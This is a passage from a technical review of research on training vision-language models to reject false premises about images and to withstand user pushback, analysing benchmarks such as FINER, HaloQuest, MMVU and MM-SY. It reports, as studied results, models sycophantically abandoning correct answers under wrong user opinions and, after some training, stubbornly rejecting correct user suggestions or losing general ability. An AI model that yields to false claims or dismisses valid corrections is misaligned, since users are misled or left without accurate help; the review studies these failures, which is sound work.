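The falls in counting accuracy are uncertain, though. MiniCPM's percentages fit 10 correct responses out of 32 before and 5 out of 30 after, and GPT-4V's fit 16 out of 31 and 12 out of 29, so the differences are only five and four questions. DeepSeek-VL's apparent gain may not be a gain, since its percentages fit 13 correct responses both times, out of 32 and then 29. The totals probably changed because a few responses went unscored. Accuracy fell for four of the five models, which is suggestive, but they all answered the same few questions, so an unusually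 hard set could have affected all of them.

In the first version, which had almost six times as many count questions, a similar paragraph raised GPT-4V's score on counts from 72% to 82%. The next table averages the changes over the five models tested in each version; only GPT-4V was tested in both.

| Claim type | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | +26 | +28 |
| Attribute | +18 | +20 |
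| Spatial relation | +19 | – |
| Scene | +8 | +27 |
| Image text | – | +12 |
| Count | +8 | −10 |

What holds up across both versions is that counts gain much less than absent objects on average. Whether they actually get worse is unclear.

Poor counting can explain why they gain little, but an actual fall needs a further explanation. There are a few plausible ones, none of which Qian and colleagues tested:

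- The user's number could steer the count. Qian and colleagues found that models sometimes describe one object several times, as though there were several of it. A model that goes through the picture step by step, looking for three people, has more opportunity to find a third.
- Checking could expose errors that a short answer hides. Someone who asks what the three people are drinking may get the reply "coffee", which states no number. A model that has to verify the count will state one, and it may be wrong.
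- The model could object correctly but give the wrong number. MAD-Bench counts "there are four people, not three" as a failure when there are two.

A lasting drop in counts after training on absent objects could have the same causes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record separately whether the model objected and whether its own number was right.

This experiment shows that a general instruction to check doesn't help equally with all types of claim. It doesn't test transfer, because the instruction names most of the types and the model itself doesn't change.

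### Training on absent objects alone

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a vision-language model only on false premises about absent objects and then reported results separately for false counts, attributes, spatial relations and image text. Newer datasets tend to mix types of false premise. *Judge Before Answer*, by Li and colleagues, includes thirteen.

The closest experiment is in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP, the image encoder that LLaVA uses, to match each image more closely to its correct caption than to faulty ones. GPT-4 made the faulty captions by inserting one to three absent objects or by removing one or two that were present. The inserted objects fell into the same three groups as in POPE. The researchers then built LLaVA-1.5-7B around the new encoder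 and asked the model yes-or-no questions.

For comparison, they also trained a version of LLaVA to caption marked regions of an image, using the attributes and relations of the objects in those regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original LLaVA | Encoder trained on objects | Trained on attributes and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, random | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
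| Existence, adversarial | 85.1 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Attribute | 64.7 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Relation | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

Training the encoder on objects raised accuracy on attributes by 3.0 points, about 70% of the gain from training that included attributes. It did not improve accuracy on relations, which rose 2.2 points with the training that included attributes. Training on objects improved accuracy more on attributes than on existence, perhaps because LLaVA already answered most existence questions correctly.

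Taken at face value, this is partial transfer, to attributes but not to relations. An encoder that represents each object more distinctly may also represent its colour better. But telling whether the dog is on the table or under it depends on how the two objects are arranged, and training on captions with an object inserted or deleted gives the model no practice in judging arrangement.

The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Even with 1,000 independent questions before and after, a difference of three points would have a margin of error of about four. Replacing the encoder also means retraining the rest of LLaVA, which can change scores by itself. The direct questions are evidence only about the share of errors a model detects, not the share it mentions, and none of them concern counts or image text.

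Another result from the same study suggests that existence scores are not a safe substitute for measuring accuracy on other kinds of claims. Jing and colleagues tried several ways of training the projector to bring image features closer to the words of a caption. One raised accuracy on random existence questions by 0.8 points but lowered accuracy on attributes by 3.7 points.

The missing experiment wouldn't take much new work. Liu and colleagues published separate prompts for generating nonexistent elements and wrong attributes, so someone could make a training set from the first prompt alone. They would have to remove examples that contain other types of false claim, such as the second surfer, and add true-premise questions in the same style. The first version of MAD-Bench could then supply most of the false-premise test questions, which they would also need to run on the untrained model.

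## Training on many claim types at once

A model trained on several types of false claim should improve on each of them, even if learning to correct one type doesn't help it correct the others. Testing on other benchmarks or training on one type at a time gives better evidence of transfer, but only some of the researchers who built mixed training sets did either.

### Thirteen types from one pipeline

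Li and colleagues made the widest mix for *Judge Before Answer*, with thirteen types of premise at three levels:

| Level | Premise types |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | Existence, visual attributes, numbers, states, text, symbols |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions, scenes |
| Reasoning | Logical relations, commonsense knowledge |

The images come from Visual Genome. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, picks out the true claims. Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, either changes them or leaves them alone, and writes the questions. Because Qwen3-32B isn't given the image, an object it swaps in could already be elsewhere in the image.

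Li and colleagues then trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to analyse the premise before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the right format, the right answer and sound reasoning.

The paper reports three measures. One is how often the model is right when it treats a question's premise as false, and another is how often it is right when it treats the premise as true. The main measure, False Premise Coverage, is less clear because its printed formula never compares the model's verdicts with the correct ones. Any model that labeled every premise either true or false would score 100%, even if the labels were wrong.

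The published scores fit a simpler reading, in which coverage is plain accuracy. If *q* is the share of questions whose premise the model rejects, and *P*<sub>F</sub> and *P*<sub>T</sub> are the other two measures, then accuracy is

$$A = qP_F + (1-q)P_T.$$

For the untrained model, 75.9 = 84.0*q* + 70.9(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 0.38. This implies that half of the questions have false premises, and the scores of the other four models imply the same. It is then possible to work out the hit and false-alarm rates:

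| Level | Coverage | False premises rejected | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 77.7 → 81.1 | 67% → 73% | 12% → 11% |
| Cognitive | 71.2 → 75.5 | 55% → 63% | 12% → 12% |
| Reasoning | 84.3 → 86.8 | 81% → 85% | 12% → 11% |
| All | 75.9 → 79.5 | 64% → 70% | 12% → 11% |

The model's *d′* rose by about 0.2 at each level, from 1.5 to 1.7 overall, so on this reading it didn't simply become more willing to object.

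The gain is small, though, and may be within the margin of error. The paper gives the untrained model's overall coverage as 75.9±0.04 without defining the margin. The margins are larger for scores based on fewer questions, which is consistent with sampling errors written as proportions. If so, 0.04 means four percentage points, slightly more than the gain. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one.

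Even a larger gain would not be evidence of transfer, because Li and colleagues trained the model on all thirteen types and used the same pipeline to make the training and test questions. A model could produce these results by learning thirteen separate habits, or by learning how Qwen3-32B words a false claim. Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning makes the model more robust on "novel or unseen examples", but they report no test on a new type or an outside benchmark. They also don't report the model's scores after fine-tuning alone, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed.

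A model's results on one set of false premises can also be a poor guide to its results on another. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected about 64% of the false premises here. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to add flaws to maths problems with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B pointed out 4.5% of these flaws unprompted and 31% when the prompt told it to check for premise errors. Many of the flaws are vague wording or bad logic rather than false claims about the image, which probably explains part of the difference.

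### HaloQuest

Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, did test their trained models on another benchmark. Their dataset has 7,140 training questions and 608 test questions about photographs and AI-generated pictures. Many of the pictures are strange, such as one of a dog dressed in newspaper. People wrote many of the questions, and language models wrote others from statements that people had marked true or false. Reviewers removed or rewrote questions that existing models answered too easily.

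About half of the test questions have false premises. The rest ask about details that are hard to see or can't be answered from the image. The dataset therefore varies the type of difficulty more than the type of false claim. Xiao and colleagues point out that its false premises mostly concern absent objects.

Wang and colleagues trained four models on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary questions about images, and then trained them further on VQA v2 and HaloQuest together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the further training. People judged the HaloQuest responses.

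| Model | HaloQuest | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 (8B) | 11.2 → 33.9 | 70.5 → 71.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl (7B) | 9.7 → 25.8 | 74.2 → 74.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 10.5 → 26.6 | 71.0 → 71.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 18.3 → 35.5 | 74.9 → 74.9 |

All four models improved a lot on HaloQuest, but none got more than about 36% right. On the false-premise questions alone, the best model scored 33%. All four also did better on the hard visual questions than they had before this training, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. The steady VQA v2 scores are weaker evidence that the training did no harm, because the training data still included VQA v2.

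The outside test was POPE, which asks directly whether objects are present, on images from Visual Genome. Averaged over POPE's three versions, accuracy rose from 52% to 61% for mPLUG-Owl and from 68% to 75% for MiniGPT-4. If half of the objects were present, as is usual for POPE, the published scores imply that on the random version MiniGPT-4 went from accepting about 32% of absent objects to about 15%, while still recognising about 75% of those present. It therefore got better at telling present objects from absent ones, rather than only answering "no" more often.

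The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline models in the POPE comparison had already trained on VQA v2, which has many yes-or-no questions. If they hadn't, some of the gain could come from those questions rather than from HaloQuest.

### Leading questions in pairs

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, tested whether a model that understands a picture can still be led into a wrong answer. They wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions by hand for their benchmark, MMVU. One question in each pair asks plainly about something in the image, and the other is a leading question that usually misstates it. The pairs cover twelve categories, including text, presence, colour, number and position.

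The training set, MMVU-Train, contains 112,000 pairs. GPT-4o, which could see the images, noted the text, objects, attributes, relationships and events in each image. It then wrote a plain question and a leading question that contradicted the facts. It was instructed to write four options that combined a right or wrong answer with a right or wrong reason, so that a model could not answer correctly just by choosing "no".

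The main score is the share of pairs with both answers right. A second score, the misleading rate, is the share of correctly answered plain questions whose leading twin the model gets wrong. Together they also give the accuracy on plain questions, because

$$\text{both right} = \text{plain right} \times (1 - \text{misleading rate}).$$

The middle column in the next table comes from this formula.

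| Model | Both right | Plain right | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.6% → 63.5% | 84% → 80% | 28% → 21% |
| InternVL2-8B | 49.7% → 58.0% | 72% → 77% | 31% → 25% |
| VILA1.5-13B | 25.8% → 37.7% | 68% → 69% | 62% → 45% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 51.6% → 53.6% | 73% → 74% | 29% → 27% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 47.1% → 51.1% | 72% → 67% | 34% → 24% |

On average, accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from resisting leading questions. So training mainly made the models act on a larger share of the errors they detect, rather than detect more errors. Two models got four or five points worse on plain questions, a drop the main score only partly reflects.

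Scores improved more on some claim types than on others. LLaVA-OneVision rose from 42% to 56% on claims about numbers but fell from 49% to 48% on claims about positions, a drop of one pair. Across the five models, scores on positions rose by three points on average, though two models' scores fell.

People wrote the test and GPT-4o wrote the training data, so a shared generator can't explain these gains. But the prompt for the training data specified much the same categories as the test, so no claim type in the test was new to the models.

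The MAD-Bench results left open whether LRV-Instruction helps models handle false claims more than ordinary training data does. A smaller comparison by Liu and colleagues helps answer this. They trained the same base model on several datasets and tested each version on 300 pairs. The model got 30% of the pairs right after training on LRV-Instruction, 30% after LLaVA's ordinary data and 46% after MMVU-Train. Although LRV-Instruction was the largest of the datasets, its false instructions gave no visible advantage on this test.

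Pairing the questions seems to have mattered too. The model got 27% of the pairs right when trained on 24,000 plain questions alone, 26% when trained on 24,000 leading questions alone, and 43% when trained on both sets. Training on both sets meant twice as many examples, but doubling the amount of ordinary data didn't help in the same way.

Liu and colleagues replaced part of a general mix of 695,000 training examples with MMVU-Train and trained three models on each version. The models trained with MMVU-Train got 5, 11 and 9 more of the 300 pairs right, but their scores on outside benchmarks changed little. Their POPE scores changed by −1.4, +0.7 and +1.0 points, and their VQA v2 scores by no more than 0.2.

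### Training on one type at a time

Researchers can also use mixed data to find out what carries over by training separate models on its parts. Xiao and colleagues did this in *FINER*. Their experiment comes closer to the missing test of absent-object training than the study that retrained LLaVA's image encoder does.

FINER-Tuning trains models with direct preference optimization. To create the training data, Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, takes a detailed image caption and changes one object, attribute or relation, for example making a car's chrome bumper yellow. Each image yields questions with true details and questions with false ones, and each question has a correct and an incorrect answer. The test uses different images from the training data, and different language models wrote its false details.

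The table shows the percentage of question pairs that InternVL3.5-8B got right. A pair counts as right only if the model answers both the true and the false question correctly. "What" questions assume a detail about an object, and in the false version one of the object's attributes is wrong. The other three types ask directly whether the details are in the image. Every row after the first used the same total amount of training data.

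| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
| Objects | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 |
| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 |

Training on objects alone helped with attributes almost as much as training on attributes did, by 4.5 points compared with 4.8. It helped much less with relations, where the gain was 4.4 points compared with 16.9 from training on relations. The encoder study also found a gain on attributes, but it found none on relations. In this experiment, a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the true question correctly too, so a model can't improve just by saying "no" more often.

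Transfer in the other direction was worse. Training on attributes or relations lowered the score on objects by three to five points. This is surprising, because a model has to find an object before it can check its colour. A possible reason is that the examples about attributes and relations are built around objects that are in the image, so the model can learn to assume that any object mentioned is present.

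Question form mattered at least as much as claim type. The "what" questions and the direct questions about attributes both contain false attributes. But training on the direct questions raised the score on "what" questions by only one point, while training on "what" questions raised it by 21. Similarly, better answers to the direct questions in POPE often didn't carry over to CP-Bench, whose questions assume the claim.

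Xiao and colleagues conclude that the training produces "a more general rejection pattern". The object row supports a limited version of this conclusion, but the drops elsewhere in the table count against it. Each row also seems to come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. The table has no columns for counts or image text.

Training on all four types gave the most even results, but the mixed model did much worse on "what" questions than the model trained only on them, probably because its training data included fewer of them.

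The training method also made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same mix cut the score on objects from 74.2 to 37.5, while preference training raised it to 76.5. Fine-tuning used a learning rate twenty times as high, so the gap may not be due to the method alone, but the drop shows that training on many claim types doesn't by itself prevent damage.

In an earlier trial, Liu and colleagues also trained on one group of leading questions at a time. The model trained on scenes, culture and relationships got 19 of 40 pairs about text and numbers right, while the model trained on text and numbers got 14. This comparison may overstate transfer because the model trained on text and numbers had worse data. GPT-4V had to write questions about text even for pictures that contained none, and the researchers found that this could produce nonsense. Leading questions greatly outnumbered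 plain ones in this trial, and every version scored between 66 and 72 on POPE, compared with 83 for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Gains on a set's own test and elsewhere

Training on several kinds of bad question can also make a model worse at ordinary ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, built a benchmark with five kinds of question that the image can't answer, including false premises, and three kinds that are misleading but still answerable. They trained three small models and scored how well each explained what was missing. Fine-tuning raised this score by 11 points on average but lowered accuracy on MMStar, a test of general ability, by 4.4. Preference training produced a smaller gain and a smaller loss.

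This barely showed up on the benchmark's own answerable questions. After fine-tuning, accuracy on them rose for two models, in one case from 76% to 90%, and fell by two points for the third. Testing for overcaution with the same kind of questions used in training can therefore miss damage elsewhere.

The next table compares average gains in percentage points. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the useful comparison is within each row.

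| Training | Models | Gain on its own test | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge Before Answer* | 1 | 3.6 | Not reported |
| HaloQuest | 4 | 18.0 | POPE 8.2 (2 models), VQA v2 0.4 |
| MMVU-Train, in a general mix | 3 | 2.8 | POPE 0.1, VQA v2 −0.1 |
| FINER-Tuning | 4 | 9.8 | HaloQuest 10.6, POPE 0.7, general ability 1.1 |
| MMOOC, fine-tuning | 3 | 10.8 | MMStar −4.4 |

FINER-Tuning has the best result on an outside benchmark: all four models trained with it improved on HaloQuest, by 6 to 19 points. HaloQuest's questions are open-ended and partly written by people, while FINER-Tuning's are mostly direct questions from templates. The models also improved slightly on general benchmarks, so they probably hadn't just become overcautious.

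The small gains on POPE are harder to interpret. The FINER models already got 86% to 90% of the questions right, so they had little room to improve, whereas mPLUG-Owl was close to guessing before its HaloQuest training. The same kind of training can look much more general when the starting model is weak.

POPE and the false-premise questions in HaloQuest also mostly test claims about absent objects, and every training set in the table includes false claims of that type. The gains on outside benchmarks are therefore evidence that training carries over to new images and wording, but not that it carries over to a new type of claim.

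## From single false claims to repeated user pushback

Pushback such as "I don't think that's right" gives a model no new claim to compare with the image, and the user may be right or wrong. The model can only check the image again, keep its answer if the second check confirms it, and change it otherwise.

Researchers use two rates to check whether a model does this. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the user gives a wrong opinion. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right when the user gives a correct one. Both rates are 0% for a model that ignores users and 100% for one that always adopts the user's opinion.

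A model can also achieve a high correction rate by accepting whatever the user says. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, tested for this with four-option questions. When LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and the user named the right option, it switched to that option 98.6% of the time. When the user objected without naming an option, it chose the right one only 3.0% of the time. It also gave up 94.6% of its correct answers when the user named a wrong option, so its corrections came mostly from following the user.

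A larger model, InternVL-1.5, found the right option 33.0% of the time without being told which it was. A model that dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three would score about the same, so this result isn't clear evidence that InternVL-1.5 re-examined the image either.

### Six ways to voice an opinion

Pi and colleagues tested pushback with eleven subsets of MME, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions that Liu and colleagues used for LRV-Instruction. Five cover existence, count, position, colour and text in the image. The other six cover posters, scenes, commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation and code. The table shows the six opinions for a question whose correct answer is "yes".

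| When the user voices it | Opinion | Is the user right? |
|---|---|---|
| With the question | I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure. | Yes |
| With the question | I don't think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure. | No |
| With the question | I think the answer is no, but I'm really not sure. | No |
| With the question | I don't think the answer is no, but I'm really not sure. | Yes |
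| After the answer "yes" | I don't think that's right. Please answer again. | No |
| After the answer "no" | I don't think that's right. Please answer again. | Yes |

The model is given the first four opinions before it answers, so they are closer to leading questions than to pushback. In the last two cases, the researchers write the model's first answer themselves.

Objections to yes-or-no answers also reveal the alternative, because rejecting "yes" leaves only "no". But if the user rejects "two" as the number of people at a table, the model still has to work out the right number.

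### Plain fine-tuning and reflection

To avoid the stubbornness that came from plain fine-tuning on misleading opinions alone, Pi and colleagues developed Sycophantic Reflective Tuning. It trains the model to write its response in three stages:

1. It describes the parts of the image that matter for the question.
2. It reasons about whether the description supports the user's opinion.
3. It gives a final answer.

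In one example, the user suggests that a picture shows the Katharinenkirche, a church in Zwickau. The trained model describes a large mosque with domes and minarets, notes that the church is Gothic, and answers "No".

The description stage comes from an earlier finding by Pi and colleagues that models changed their answers less often when given a written description instead of the image. GPT-4o, for example, changed 12.4% of its answers with images and 7.5% with descriptions. However, the descriptions contained the correct answer, so the models no longer had to find it in a picture.

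The next table compares the methods. The *d′* column treats a correction as a hit and a sycophantic change as a false alarm.

| Model | Method | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.0% | 34.4% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.2% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% | 1.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective tuning without stage 2 | 1.6% | 10.2% | 0.89 |
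| Qwen2-VL-7B | Prompt asking for the stages | 35.1% | 60.0% | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.3% | 41.7% | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.2% | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% | 0.84 |

The *d′* values are only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different questions. A model probably has less confidence in its wrong answers, and low-confidence answers change more easily. This could produce a positive *d′* even in a model that can't distinguish good objections from bad ones.

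Even so, reflective tuning gives the best trade-off for both models. It keeps most of Qwen's correction rate and removes about three-quarters of its sycophancy. Plain fine-tuning removes nearly all of the sycophancy but also more than four-fifths of the corrections.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning changes two things at once, since the reflective training data also includes users who are right. The version without stage 2 is better evidence about reflection itself. It still describes the image before answering, but its correction rate is only 10.2%, so a description alone does little to keep the model open to correction. Asking an untrained Qwen to follow the stages made it give in far more often than before, so the format alone isn't enough either.

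The 28.9% figure may slightly overstate how well the model corrects itself. When Pi and colleagues trained on smaller sets of about 8,000, 15,000 and 23,000 examples, the correction rates were 21.4%, 22.3% and 18.9%. The sycophancy rate stayed between 3.0% and 3.6% throughout. With reflection, 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds instead of 2 minutes 9 seconds.

### Following the user or looking again

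The MME scores for each kind of opinion reveal more about what the models learned. The maximum over the eleven subsets is 2,200. These are Qwen2-VL-7B's scores:

| Situation | No training | Plain fine-tuning | Reflective tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 1,847 | 1,754 | 1,827 |
| User suggests the right answer | 2,025 | 1,774 | 1,877 |
| User suggests the wrong answer | 1,261 | 1,747 | 1,879 |
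| User objects to a right answer | 1,659 | 1,736 | 1,869 |
| User objects to a wrong answer | 1,582 | 1,794 | 1,865 |

Pi and colleagues attribute the plainly fine-tuned model's stubbornness to a learned preference for its original response, but the last row complicates this explanation. The first answer in those conversations is always wrong, so a model that stuck to it would score zero, yet the fine-tuned model scored 1,794. It seems to have learned to ignore the conversation and answer the question afresh, which usually produces the answer it would have given anyway.

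The reflective model scored almost the same whether the user suggested the right answer or the wrong one. Both scores were about 50 points higher than when the user gave no opinion. LLaVA shows a similar pattern after reflective tuning, with 1,422 for right suggestions and 1,414 for wrong ones. An opinion of either kind seems to make these models check the image more carefully, and much of the correction rate may come from this extra checking rather than from what the user said.

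That is a sensible way to treat a user who gives no reasons. But a user can also give a reason, such as a third person half hidden behind the door, and this test can't show whether the trained model would use such a hint well.

The test does show some transfer. The training questions came from eight datasets of photographs, charts, documents, diagrams and other images. MME was not among them, and its questions about translation and code have no obvious counterpart in the training data. The test opinions also differ from the training opinions because they give no reasons. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training opinions, and its published instructions were to write rebuttals that cite details of the image.

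However, the training data included opinions voiced both with the question and in a second turn, so the results don't show whether learning to resist one kind helps a model resist the other. Someone could easily test this by training on each half of the data separately. Pi and colleagues also publish only totals over the eleven subsets, so it is unclear whether the models became as resistant on questions about counts as on questions about existence.

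### Resistance across claim types

Li and colleagues did separate the types. Their benchmark, MM-SY, takes 150 questions from each of ten categories of TDIUC, a dataset of simple questions about images. After the model answers correctly, the user asks it to choose a particular wrong option, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone.

Before any special training, models changed their answers under user pushback most often on object presence and counting, at about 70% each. The average was 67% for positions, 65% for colours and 55% for recognising objects. Most training against false premises covers claims about object presence, which were among the easiest for users to overturn.

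Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they added 1,000 dialogues to the model's usual mix of 665,000 examples. For direct preference optimization, they used 10,000 dialogues. In both sets, some users were wrong and others were right. The table gives LLaVA's sycophancy rates for five of the categories.

| Category | No training | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
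|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 98.9% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Counting | 98.2% | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Colour | 98.2% | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| Other attributes | 98.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| Position | 98.4% | 20.9% | 6.9% |

The improvement is large and very even. Its exact size is uncertain because the detailed rates for fine-tuning average about 18% over the ten categories, while the main results give 25.4%. More importantly, the training questions were a random sample from the same dataset and used the same two-turn format. The test therefore used new questions with familiar kinds of task and the objection in the same position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the training generalises.

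The main results also show how much willingness to accept corrections the models lost:

| Model | Training | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Accepts the right answer | Finds the right answer unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Preference training | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| InternVL-1.5 | None | 90.6% | 98.6% | 33.0% |
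| InternVL-1.5 | Fine-tuning | 18.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| InternVL-1.5 | Preference training | 13.2% | 29.7% | 35.2% |

After preference training, LLaVA rejected nearly every suggestion, including the right ones. After fine-tuning, InternVL accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Both models were trained on examples in which the user was right, so such examples don't reliably keep a model from rejecting correct suggestions.

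Two results are more encouraging. Fine-tuning made LLaVA much better at finding the right answer when the user objected without naming it, and InternVL still accepted some corrections after preference training. But InternVL initially answered only about 100 of the 1,500 questions wrongly, so the rise in its correction rate from 33.0% to 35.2% amounts to roughly two questions.

Training LLaVA to resist pushback barely improved its answers to direct questions about objects. Its score on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.6 with either kind of training, even though its sycophancy rate fell by 69 to 89 points. The model may have learned only to keep to its first reading of the image.

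None of these studies directly tested the opposite step, whether training on absent objects helps a model resist pushback. A comparison of existing models gives some reason to doubt that it would. Aranya and Desai tested six models on medical images and found that those least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what training would do, but it shows that accurate descriptions and resistance to pressure don't always go together.

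Attention to the image seems to be one link between the two. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of training increased LLaVA's attention to the image in its later layers. When they increased that attention directly, without training, LLaVA's sycophancy rate fell from 94.6% to 64.4%, and it found the right answer unaided 10.3% of the time, up from 3.0%. But its acceptance of right answers fell from 98.6% to 67.0%, and its POPE score dropped by about two points. The same change made another model, BLIP-2, worse at finding the right answer unaided.

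### When later questions build on the false claim

A user can also keep using a false claim without ever disputing an answer. FPCO-Dialog tests this by repeating one false description. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, made the later questions depend on the false claim. Each of their dialogues has six turns:

1. The user asks about something basic, such as what an object is or how many there are.
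2. The user asks about finer details, such as colours and positions.
3. The user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why an absent animal is running.
4. The user refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it".
5. The user asks the model to draw a conclusion from the false detail.
6. The user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

GPT-5 compares each response with a reference answer. The table shows the percentage correct for seven of the eleven models tested. The last column gives the share of dialogues in which a model answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly.

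| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 51.5 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 72.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 | 23.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 37.0 |
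| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 | 41.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly handled about half of the false premises when they first appeared, but only 5% of the later questions that relied on conclusions drawn from them. Evidently, a model that rejects a false claim once may still accept it when the user carries on as if it were true. The drop is not inevitable, since Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 hardly declined between turns 3 and 5.

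Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the conversation history, which increasingly outweighs the image. The recovery on turn 6 fits this explanation, because it shows that the models can still use the image when the user directs them back to it. However, the kind of question also changes with each turn, and accuracy had already fallen to between 22% and 42% on turn 2, before the main false claim. Asking the later questions in a fresh conversation, with the false detail stated explicitly, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the history.

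Their remedy doesn't train the model. When the model is uncertain, the method feeds image features back into its intermediate layers. It also mixes the model's usual predictions with predictions made without the conversation history:

$$L_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{full}} + \alpha L_{\text{image}}.$$

*L*<sub>full</sub> contains the scores for possible next words given the whole conversation, and *L*<sub>image</sub> contains the scores given only the image and the current question. The weight *α* increases when the image strongly changes what the model would have guessed from the question alone.

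The resulting improvement was close to zero, though Jiang and colleagues describe it as significant. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on turn 5 rose from 3.15% to 3.50%. It answered turns 3 to 5 all correctly in six of 2,000 dialogues (0.30%), up from three (0.15%). Six other methods for reducing hallucination, including VCD, also changed the scores on turns 3 to 5 by less than a point.

Part of the problem may be that removing the history doesn't remove the false claim when the user states it in the current question, as on turn 3. On turn 4, the model can't tell what "it" refers to without the history.

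This experiment does not test whether training transfers, because the model's weights don't change. It would be a demanding test for a model trained on single false premises, because turn 3 resembles that training but turns 4 and 5 do not. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that errors built up through the conversation and that models were especially weak on questions that required them to reject a premise.

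### Newer models under pressure

Repeating an objection may matter less than raising it at all. When Li and colleagues had users press the same wrong opinion up to five times, the sycophancy rates of three older models rose by less than five points after the first round.

For newer models, an average can stay stable even when many individual answers change. In *Just Keep Prompting*, Moezzi, Galoaa and colleagues (2026) challenged GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B up to ten times after each answer. They used 80 questions about videos and three kinds of challenge, for 720 conversations. The wording of the challenges appears in Augmented Cognition Lab's *Gaslight Turing Test*, a public leaderboard based on the same method. One challenge is "No, I disagree. I do not think that is correct." Another is only a question about whether the model is sure, and the third adds a summary of the model's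 earlier reasoning.

Accuracy changed modestly between the first answer and the last, but individual answers changed between right and wrong in both directions, and in many conversations the model switched back and forth. GPT-4o was the least stable. Qwen3-VL-30B had the highest final accuracy, but it became confidently wrong when users directly contradicted it.

The leaderboard's main score multiplies final accuracy by the share of conversations in which the model never changed its answer. A model that corrects a mistake therefore gains accuracy but loses credit for stability. Training for a high score could produce the same stubbornness that plain fine-tuning did.

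Moving from one turn to two also affects current models very differently. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason before answering, on clock faces, pathology images, maths figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly, then had a user push a wrong answer either with the question or in a second turn. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

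| Model | With the question | In a second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
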